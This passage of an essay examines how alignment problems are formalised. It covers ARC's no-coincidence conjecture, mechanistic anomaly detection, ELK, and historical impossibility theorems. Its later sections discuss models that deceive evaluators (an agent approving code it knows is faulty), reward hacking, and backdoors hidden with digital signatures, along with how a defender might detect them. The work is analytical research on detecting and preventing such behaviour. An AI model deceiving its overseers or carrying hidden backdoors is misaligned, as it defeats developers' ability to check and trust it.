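The conjecture has to let *V* make some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2*n*. Only 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases now matter, and each has a 2<sup>−*n*</sup> chance of violating the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/*e*, or 37%. No visible structure separates the circuits that have the property from those that don't. Neyman therefore expects *V* to accept any circuit that leaves those bits unchanged, including the majority that lack the property. Such circuits are rare enough to fit within the 1% allowance.

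Without that allowance, *V* would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. "Does *C* have property *P*?" is in coNP because one bad input proves that the answer is no. It is also as hard as any question in coNP. Given any circuit *D* with *n* input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and changes nothing if *D*(*x*) = 1 but flips every bit of *z* if *D*(*x*) = 0. When *z* is all zeros, the output ends in *n* zeros exactly if *D*(*x*) = 1, so the new circuit has property *P* exactly if *D* never outputs 1. (Neyman's footnote states this last step backwards, but the argument works.)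 A verifier that never made mistakes would therefore provide short proofs for every "yes" in coNP, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) reduces the error rate, moving the 99% closer to 100%, by giving each circuit a second test. Whether *V* wrongly accepts a circuit *C* is a question in NP, because the advice and an input that violates property *P* together prove the error. There is therefore an efficient translation *f* such that *f*(*C*) lacks *P* exactly when *V* wrongly accepts *C*. The new verifier accepts *C* only if *V* accepts both *C* and *f*(*C*). Every circuit that has *P* still passes, because *f*(*C*) then has it too. The new verifier wrongly accepts *C* only if *V* wrongly accepts both *C* and *f*(*C*).

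To get a lower error rate from this, De Bona has to assume that *V* catches at least some fixed share δ of the translated circuits. That assumption could fail, because the translation might carry over whatever fooled *V* the first time. If δ is 10%, then 88 rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to below one in a million. If each translation also squares the size of the circuit, the running time is still polynomial for a fixed error rate, but those rounds multiply its exponent by 2<sup>88</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

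Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that the amplified version seems plausible given the resources it requires, so even a proof that the original conjecture implies it without De Bona's extra assumption wouldn't lower his confidence in the principle much. An amplification that required far fewer resources would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so a low enough error rate would correspond to less than one circuit, which means there would be no errors.

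### What it would take to settle it

If the conjecture is false, then for every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits, there is a circuit with property *P* that no short advice can make the verifier accept. This statement has the same form as an impossibility theorem about alignment. There are several obstacles to proving it.

If NP = coNP, an error-free verifier exists, and the conjecture is true as long as *P* really is rare. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but points out that a disproof should therefore be very hard to find. Nobody has proved P ≠ NP. As of mid-November 2026, the Alignment Research Center had announced neither a proof nor a refutation of its conjecture.

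A refutation also can't simply present a family of circuits with a proof that they all have the property because, as one reader pointed out, that proof could itself serve as the advice. Neyman agreed, but replied that someone might still show that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. Obfuscation doesn't provide an easy counterexample either. If someone obfuscates a circuit whose structure is plain, the advice can contain the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices, since the conjecture requires only that the advice exists, even if nobody can find it.

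Neyman thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms, because they can't rule out the extremely unlikely event that some large circuit has the property by chance. Weaker evidence could come from proposing a particular verifier and seeing whether it survives attempts to break it, or from looking at examples. Neyman reports that in the group's experiments, the small circuits with property *P* had very obvious structure. But the estimates above already predict this for random examples, and the conjecture is about every example.

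Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, would take a refutation of the conjecture as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect to find them inside AI models. But the negation implies only that each verifier misses at least one circuit, which might differ between verifiers and might not resemble anything gradient descent produces. A refutation would still weaken the Alignment Research Center's plan, because the hope that explanations exist for trained networks rests on the general belief that they always exist.

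### A version for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson wanted to move the conjecture closer to the systems people care about, but ran into the collapse problem again. In a network with random weights, the outputs for two different inputs may become more alike with each layer, depending on the activation function, the simple function that each neuron applies to its total input.

ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, so its average output is positive. If the signals for two inputs start with a correlation of 0.5, a very wide ReLU layer raises it to 0.61, and the next layer raises it to 0.68. After many layers, the network hardly distinguishes between inputs. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes its average output zero for normally distributed inputs. The same correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and continues towards zero.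 Dunbar and Aaronson show that, in wide enough networks with suitably scaled weights, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has zero average in this sense. Tanh meets both conditions without modification.

They then state a version of the conjecture for neural networks and are agnostic about whether it is true. The network has *n* inputs, *n* outputs and tanh activations. The coincidence is that none of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output in which every number is negative.

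As stated, this version seems to be false for an uninteresting reason. A random output is all negative with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, and there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs, so on average one input gives such an output. If the outputs are close to independent, the chance that no input does is about 37%. *V* would have to accept all of those networks, so it couldn't reject 99%. The reversible version avoids this problem because it has 2<sup>2*n*</sup> relevant inputs, not 2<sup>*n*</sup>. This version could probably be repaired just as easily by making the coincidence concern only the first half of the outputs. On average, about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> inputs would then make that half all negative, and a network where none did would be very surprising.

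A repaired version would still be less secure than the version about circuits. Mathematicians have proved that the outputs of random reversible circuits are independent up to an exponentially small error. For networks of practical width, Dunbar and Aaronson show independence only up to a polynomially small error. The estimate for *P* involves exponentially many inputs, so errors of that size could matter.

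### Repair or evasion

The Alignment Research Center isn't committed to the conjecture's wording and would want to revise it if a clever sampling method made the conjecture trivial. Neyman thinks the conjecture might be false for a reason unrelated to explanations, but that it is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. It would be true for an unsatisfying reason if, for example, a verifier could meet both conditions using advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

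If people can rewrite a claim whenever it fails, it can never be refuted, so revisions need to be fair. A reasonable standard seems to be that an opponent of the informal claim would accept the reason for the change. The revisions so far seem to meet it. Sampling made the "always outputs 1" version true, so by revising it the group gave up a result in its own favour. The collapse of random circuits made the early versions false by making the supposed coincidence ordinary, and someone who thinks Gowers's principle is wrong would agree that those versions didn't test it. My suggested repair to the neural-network version also meets the standard, since nobody on either side thinks a 37% chance is outrageous.

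A harder case would arise if someone found circuits that had property *P* but no short advice, while random circuits behaved as expected. The group could call those circuits unnatural and exclude them. Gowers's principle doesn't exclude unnatural objects, so this would leave a weaker claim under the same name. The weaker claim might still be enough for explaining neural networks, but only with a separate argument that training never produces the excluded circuits.

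It helps to say in advance what would refute a conjecture. Hilton did this for the assumption that *P* is rare among random reversible circuits. If that turned out to be false, calling *P* an outrageous coincidence would no longer make sense, and the group would have to abandon the conjecture. By contrast, Mike Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center in 2026, described the informal belief in a way that no example could refute. The group accepts that heuristic arguments sometimes fail, and holds that a more sophisticated argument would then explain the failure. If a failure remains unexplained, the group can always say that the better argument hasn't been found yet. The belief can turn out to be wrong only if it is stated formally, with a limit on the length of the explanation.

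### The matching sampling principle

Another formal claim, which has also gone through several versions, underlies the Alignment Research Center's estimators of catastrophic behaviour. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), Neyman gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate each chance separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10<sup>−18</sup>, whereas someone who doesn't would need about 10<sup>18</sup> samples to see the catastrophe once.

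The first attempt at a matching sampling principle was that, for every network architecture, there is an estimator of the network's average output that does at least as well as sampling. The estimator receives the network's weights, an explanation π of about the same length as the weights, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random inputs.
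- Its squared error is at most ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the network's output, which is what that many samples would achieve on average.
- It is "mechanistic".

This version has a trivial solution, because π can contain the average itself. The revised version gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the average output in a randomly chosen context. With a 100-bit context, there are 2<sup>100</sup> averages, far too many to list in π, so the explanation has to contain something more general. Neyman is willing to endorse the revised version.

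It still claims only that a good explanation exists. The "train and explain" variant requires an algorithm that produces the explanation in about the time training takes, so the whole process would take about twice as long as training alone. Another variant removes ε by treating a batch of *m* runs as a single larger network, but it yields the original principle only if one estimator works for every *m*. More recently, a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* described a family of estimators, one for each amount of compute, instead of a single one.

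The principle also depends on the word "mechanistic", which none of these changes affects and nobody has defined. Without that condition, sampling would satisfy the other two, and the principle would be trivially true. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator works from the network's structure and never treats the inputs it has checked as representative of the rest. Suppose it starts from a heuristic estimate that the average output is 0, then runs the network on 100 of its 2<sup>*n*</sup> inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would estimate 1, but the mechanistic estimator should estimate 100/2<sup>*n*</sup>, because there is no structural reason to expect a 1 on any other input.

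Neyman offers a rule of thumb, admittedly not quite right, that a mechanistic estimator avoids random sampling. Winer allows an estimator to choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it draws no conclusion about the others, and warns that readers won't come away with a complete sense of the concept. Neyman argues that the group's opinions about what counts as mechanistic are still strong enough to guide its research. That is plausible when someone proposes a particular algorithm, since people can look at it and decide. But those opinions wouldn't be enough for a proof that no mechanistic estimator can match sampling, because the proof has to cover algorithms nobody has looked at.

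The group has made progress on special cases, including networks with random weights and the volume of the region where several random half-spaces overlap. In both, the explanation is empty because a random object has no special structure to describe. These results support the claim that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling, but they don't test whether a short explanation can capture everything that training puts into a network, which is the part that resembles Gowers's principle. The group's work on two-layer networks comes closer to testing this, because it trains the second layer and uses advice, but in 2025 that problem was only partly solved.

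### A hope without a conjecture

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the plan to check whether a model's output looks good for the usual reason. Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it. Winer couldn't begin to explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at the Alignment Research Center could spell it out, although many colleagues remained optimistic.

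Suppose a detector *C* outputs 1 if a model's output looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A clever model might fool *C*, so the group wants a second function, *A*, that outputs 1 when *C* outputs 0 for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to minimise the average of max(*C*, *A*), which would penalise outputs that only look safe. Neyman sketches this plan in a footnote and says that the sketch leaves many details unexplained.

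The formula is exact except for *A*, which stands for the whole unsolved problem. There are no conditions for *A* to meet, so a builder can't propose a trivial *A* and claim success, and a breaker can't prove that no *A* exists. Winer thinks that if the idea worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For now, the group has mostly set it aside while trying to explain why models get low loss.

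## Whether the formal problem is still the original problem

Each time the Alignment Research Center reworded its no-coincidence conjecture, it had to judge whether the new version still expressed Gowers's idea. Anyone who formalises ELK has to make the same kind of judgement. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what happens when someone replaces a vague concept with an exact one. Mathematicians and computer scientists have several times made an informal goal exact and then proved it unreachable, and how people responded is informative.

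### Carnap and Strawson

Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. One of his examples in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) is the word "fish", which once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales, because they could state many more general truths about the animals that remained. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, to have exact rules, and to be fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws, with simplicity less important than these three. He thought we can ask whether an explication is satisfactory but not whether it is correct, because the old concept is too vague for that second question to have an answer.

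Peter Strawson objected in a 1963 essay that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject. The replacement doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the everyday concept, he argued, just as a physiology textbook doesn't help someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied in the same volume that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that a special tool does some of them better.

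That reply works well for tools that people can try out. If a builder trains a model to meet a strange definition of honesty, other people can question the model and find out whether the definition served them. Nobody can try out an impossibility theorem. Its main practical effect is that people stop looking for a solution, and if the theorem was about a different concept, they may never find out. The breaker also has a motive to choose whichever concept makes the theorem easiest to prove. Strawson's objection therefore seems more serious for proofs of unsolvability than for most other uses of exact concepts.

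### Kreisel's squeeze

In *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs* (1967), Georg Kreisel described a case where one can show that an exact concept matches an informal one. The informal concept is logical validity. A sentence is valid if it is true whatever things exist and whatever its non-logical words mean, as "every dog is a dog" is. Kreisel considered sentences of first-order logic, which can generalise about things but not about properties, and argued in three steps:

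1. If the standard rules of proof yield a sentence, it is valid. Anyone who understands the rules can see that they lead only from truths to truths.
2. If a sentence is valid, it is true in every model that mathematicians can build from sets. Each model is one way things might be, and a valid sentence is true however things are.
3. If a sentence is true in every such model, the rules yield it. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.

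The steps form a loop, so exactly the same sentences are derivable from the rules, valid, and true in every model. Kreisel didn't have to define validity, because he used only two features of it that hardly anyone would dispute, and a theorem supplied the remaining step. The argument determines which sentences are valid, but not what "valid" means.

A squeeze fails if the two exact concepts don't cover the same cases. This happens in second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties. No set of rules yields every second-order sentence that is true in all models, so step 3 is false and the informal concept could lie anywhere between the two exact ones.

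Nobody has found a sufficient condition and a necessary condition for "the model knows that the diamond is gone" that are close together. The seven signs in the ELK report come close to a sufficient condition. A necessary condition might be that some function of the model's activations reveals the theft. The gap between the two is wide, because a model that has received the thief's encrypted plan but never decrypted it meets only the necessary condition.

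Fortunately, an impossibility proof needs only one side of the squeeze for each of its parts. Let *S*<sub>0</sub>, *I*<sub>0</sub> and *F*<sub>0</sub> be the methods, instances and failures that the informal game recognises, even though nobody can list them. A proof about the formal *S*, *I* and *F* carries over to the informal game if three things hold:

- *S* contains every method in *S*<sub>0</sub>.
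- *I* contains no instance outside *I*<sub>0</sub>.
- Every outcome that meets *F* is also a failure by *F*<sub>0</sub>.

Any method the game allows belongs to *S*, so by the theorem it meets *F* on some instance in *I*. The game allows that instance and counts that outcome as a failure, so the method also fails in the informal sense. If *S* is too wide, *I* too narrow or *F* too strict, the theorem becomes harder to prove, but a proof would still apply to the original problem.

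### Turing's clerk

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that decides whether any given sentence of first-order logic is valid. To prove that there isn't one, somebody had to define what counts as a procedure. Alan Turing did this in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) by analysing how a clerk calculates by hand on squared paper.

The clerk can use only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. For a similar reason, only finitely many states of mind matter. At each step the clerk sees a limited number of squares, and their contents and the clerk's state of mind determine the next move. Turing described a simple machine that can do anything such a clerk can do, and proved that no machine of this kind solves Hilbert's problem.

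The clerk matters because *S* has to contain every procedure that Hilbert would have accepted. A patient clerk with enough paper can also imitate any Turing machine, but the proof doesn't need this. Alonzo Church had reached the same negative result shortly before Turing, using a different definition. Gödel found Church's definition unconvincing but accepted Turing's analysis. The two definitions cover exactly the same functions, although Church and Turing started from quite different ideas.

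Mathematicians have treated the question as closed ever since, and they have kept the definition. In 1900 Hilbert had also asked for a process that decides whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. He never defined "process", but when Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no Turing machine can do this, mathematicians accepted it as the answer to Hilbert's question. Logicians meanwhile looked for narrower classes of sentences that a procedure can decide, which meant restricting *I* without changing *S*.

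Turing could analyse a familiar practice, because people had calculated by fixed rules for centuries. Anyone formalising ELK lacks this advantage, because there is no such practice of training models to be honest about things their developers can't check.

### A privacy goal that nobody could meet

In *Towards a Methodology for Statistical Disclosure Control* (1977), the statistician Tore Dalenius said that a published statistic discloses something about a person if it lets someone estimate a fact about that person more accurately than they could without it. Computer scientists later aimed to prevent any such disclosure, though Dalenius doubted that agencies could do so without giving up statistics altogether.

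Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can meet a natural formal version of the goal. In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is private, and an outsider knows only that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A table of average heights then reveals Gross's height, even though she wasn't measured.

The general proof hands the outsider a scrambled secret:

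1. A useful release must contain something that the outsider could not have predicted.
2. From this unpredictable part, compute a string of random-looking bits. Write a private fact about someone as bits too, and flip each bit where the string has a 1.
3. Give the result to the outsider as background knowledge. Without the release it looks like noise, and with the release anyone can undo the flips and read the fact.

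Published statistics often contain deliberate errors, so the full proof uses a scrambling method that tolerates them.

Dwork concluded that the goal asked for the wrong thing. The table reveals Gross's height whether or not Gross takes part in the survey, so it is hard to say that the survey betrayed Gross. *F* covered outcomes that weren't failures in the sense that mattered. The replacement, differential privacy, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, compares a release computed with a person's record to one computed without it. A mechanism *M* has this property at level ε if, for any databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *R*,

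Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *R*]

With ε = 0.1, one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105. An agency counting a city's smokers can achieve this by adding random noise with an average size of 10, which hardly matters if the count is 20,000. A study may still show that smoking causes cancer and so raise a smoker's insurance premium, but it would have done so even without that smoker's record. The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

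Strawson could fairly call this a change of subject. But the change was made openly, and the theorem gave a good reason for it by showing that the old goal was incompatible with publishing anything useful.

### Black-box obfuscation

Obfuscated code should ideally reveal nothing except what the program does. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) defined this precisely as the "virtual black box" property. It requires that anything someone can efficiently work out from the obfuscated code can also be worked out efficiently by only running the program on inputs of their choice. They constructed programs that no obfuscator can protect to this standard.

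A simplified version uses two programs that share a pair of secrets, *a* and *b*, each 100 random bits long. Program *C* outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and 0 otherwise. Program *D* takes another program as input, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b*. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed *C* to *D* and get a 1. Someone who can only run them has to guess a secret to tell *C* from a program that always outputs 0, and a million guesses succeed with probability about 10<sup>−24</sup>. The code therefore reveals something that running the programs doesn't. The full proof combines *C* and *D* into one program.

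A company that wants to protect its tax software could object that it would never write such an odd program. Barak and colleagues partly answered this objection by constructing secure encryption and signature schemes with the same defect, so limiting the promise to useful programs isn't enough.

Cryptographers then tried weakening the standard and narrowing the range of programs it had to cover. Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, indistinguishability obfuscation, and left open whether anyone could meet it. Garg, Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate method for meeting it in 2013, and the weaker standard turned out to be enough for much of what people had wanted from black boxes. Other researchers kept the original standard and met it, under certain assumptions, for very simple programs, such as those that check a password. The 2001 theorem ruled out meeting the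 original standard for all programs, which was not a reason to give up on hiding code.

### Navier–Stokes with and without a force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, viscosity and outside forces. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for an answer since 2000. In its official description of the problem, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

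| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution |
| B | A repeating box | None | Every smooth starting flow has a smooth solution |
| C | All of space | Any smooth force | Some choice of starting flow and force has no smooth solution |
| D | A repeating box | Any smooth force | Some choice of starting flow and force has no smooth solution |

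Fefferman explains that the options give solvers some leeway while keeping the heart of the problem. But C isn't the negation of A. They could both be true if smooth solutions always existed without an external force but could break down under a suitably chosen one.

OpenAI proved C and D in September 2026 in *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*. The paper constructs a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and a bounded time, that acts on a fluid initially at rest and makes its speed unbounded while its energy stays bounded. The proof starts with a flow and defines the force as whatever balances the other terms in the equation. This works for any flow, so C would be trivial if the force didn't have to be smooth. The hard part was finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth.

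Experts disagreed about whether this answered the question. Howlett's *Scientific American* article from that month, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes Luis Silvestre as saying that the prize problem was settled but the main problem wasn't. Most groups had been looking for a blowup that a fluid produces by itself. Diego Córdoba, who had developed the underlying method with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, pointed out that every fluid we know of is under some force.

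Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that Fefferman was thrilled that the problem was solved, but finds blowup in a container less interesting than blowup in open space because the wall may be responsible. Critics of the outside force made much the same complaint. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026), a paper on flow through porous material, likewise treats results with and without a wall as answers to different versions of the singularity problem for frictionless fluids.

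More evidence on whether the force was contrived came within weeks, and it was mixed. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) is about flows that become symmetric around an axis, and it requires the force to be analytic, which is stricter than smooth. A zero force is analytic, but a nonzero force confined to a bounded region can't be. As Howlett reported, the result means that OpenAI's method can't produce a blowup without a force. Cao, Chi and Nie (2026), in *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, proved that for a fluid starting at rest, every smooth force is arbitrarily close to one that causes a blowup, but only for measures of closeness that give little enough weight to fine ripples.

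In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup with no force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies nearby. The September limit on OpenAI's method didn't apply to theirs. By Fefferman's account, A and B can't both hold if such a flow exists, and since zero counts as a smooth force, the new proof also fits the breakdown statements.

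The two versions of the problem therefore got the same answer, as the mathematician Terence Tao had thought likely. Just before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that it was widely expected that a smooth force could cause a blowup, and that one should be possible even without a force. But for ten weeks mathematicians had a proof of only the version that many of them cared less about.

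The Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize only for a complete solution to the problem as the official description defines it. Three days after OpenAI's proof, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem apparently settled. Tao cares less about either wording and regards solving such problems as a proxy for understanding.

Other experts would have asked a different question, one that a proof of blowup doesn't settle. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) describes an emphasis, associated with the mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya, on whether the equations still determine a single future for the fluid after smoothness breaks down.

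### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Both Navier–Stokes proofs have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. Lean checks that a formal sentence follows from the definitions and axioms. As Quanta Magazine notes, people still have to check that this sentence is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. For Navier–Stokes, they have to check two translations, one from the question about fluids to Fefferman's statements and another from those statements to Lean. The September dispute was about the first translation, which Lean can't check.

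A small mistake in a statement can make it trivial to prove. An erratum to Fefferman's description adds that when the fluid is in a repeating box, the pressure must repeat as well. Suppose someone omits this condition and asks for a proof that some unforced flow starts out smooth and reaches unbounded speed. The proof can take a fluid at rest and let all of it move in the *x* direction at speed *t*/(1 − *t*), with pressure −*x*/(1 − *t*)<sup>2</sup>. The velocity is the same everywhere, so it repeats and viscosity has no effect. The acceleration and the push from the pressure are both 1/(1 − *t*)<sup>2</sup>, so the equation holds, and the speed becomes unbounded as *t* approaches 1. Lean would certify this proof, which is correct but useless. Fefferman's breakdown statements exclude it because they require that no smooth solution exists, and here one does, since the fluid could also stay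 at rest.

In the same November post, Tao also mentions an enormous proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that exists only in Lean. Hardly anyone understands the proof yet, but the hypothesis is short and uses standard terms, so checking its translation into Lean is comparatively easy. By contrast, a person can follow the proof of the ELK impossibility theorem in a few minutes. Nearly all the doubt is about whether the theorem's definitions match the informal problem, so a Lean version would add little. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) makes a related distinction between correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and says that the prize rules concern both.

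### Tests of faithfulness

Nobody has a list of every method the informal game allows, so nobody can directly check that *S* contains them all. There are four indirect tests, and the cases above show why each is needed.

- The formal version should agree with people's judgement in clear cases. The formal version of Dalenius's goal didn't, because it counted the table of heights as a betrayal of Terry Gross.
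- The result should survive a change to a rival formalization. Turing's did, and so did the answer to the Navier–Stokes question once the unforced proof existed. The impossibility of obfuscation didn't survive the move from black boxes to a weaker standard.
- The proof should not use an assumption that the informal game would reject. For many mathematicians, the outside force was such an assumption.
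- The proof should not exclude methods that the game allows. Turing analysed the clerk so carefully in order to pass this test.

An assumption that makes the breaker's task harder doesn't weaken an impossibility proof, because a breaker who succeeds under the assumption can also succeed without it. But the same assumption may prevent a proof that some method works from applying to the original problem, because the method could fail in cases the assumption rules out.

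### The ELK theorem

Friedl and colleagues proved that a training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator if it is indifferent between all agents that do well in training. The theorem covers clear cases of dishonesty, such as an agent that recognises a hidden fault in some code and approves the code anyway. The proof doesn't depend on the near-ties that the definition also counts as dishonest. Friedl and colleagues also noticed that the original report never specified whose latent variables it referred to. They chose the variables hidden from the developers, because all the difficulties in the report involve those variables.

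The result probably holds under other definitions of an honest answer. Friedl and colleagues define it as the agent's best guess at a variable's value, but they list other options, including the agent's probability for each value and its expected value. The argument requires only that rewarding the truth and rewarding the evaluator's opinion are equivalent in training and diverge later, which can happen under any of these definitions.

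The theorem's assumptions are less of a problem than they seem. The shared variables only make the breaker's task harder. So does allowing only questions about the values of variables, and not about what causes what. The theorem also puts no limit on computing time, so in that respect *S* is wider than the original problem requires.

The assumption of indifference is harder to defend. In the informal game, the builder may argue that training would arrive at the good reporter, but the assumption rules out this argument. The theorem therefore leaves out methods that the game allows, such as penalties on slow reporters.

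The theorem also does not cover a builder who reads the agent's beliefs from its internal model. It seems to capture the question of whether correct feedback on behaviour is enough by itself, but not whether any strategy can solve ELK.

### The backdoor game

The backdoor game produced a positive and a negative theorem, which have different weaknesses. The negative theorem is that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can protect all polynomial-size circuits. The random trigger doesn't weaken this result, because it restricts the attacker, who wins anyway. Limiting the functions to outputs of 0 and 1 also seems harmless, since ARC suggests reading a model's output one bit at a time and perhaps ignoring bits that reflect only differences in phrasing.

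A critic can object that real developers would have the training record, and that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such precisely built circuits, though the rules of the ELK game would allow them. The theorem is a good answer to whether someone with only a finished program and a suspicious input can always catch a backdoor efficiently, but not to whether developers can catch their own deceptive model.

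The positive theorem, about defenders with unlimited time, depends on the trigger being random. ARC used a random trigger as a stand-in because a deceptive model's internal reasoning is hard to formalise. A proof that a defence works has to cover every trigger the informal problem allows, and this proof leaves out the triggers a deceptive model would choose.

Neither theorem's result carries over well to rival formalizations. If the attacker picks the trigger, defence is impossible in general. An earlier paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, shows how to use a digital signature scheme to hide a backdoor from a defender who has to judge the model without any suspicious input. The same paper gives a way to catch that backdoor when an input arrives, by averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input, provided the model is smooth enough. If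 several games with different constraints on the attacker gave the same result, there would be better reason to believe that it holds for deceptive models too.
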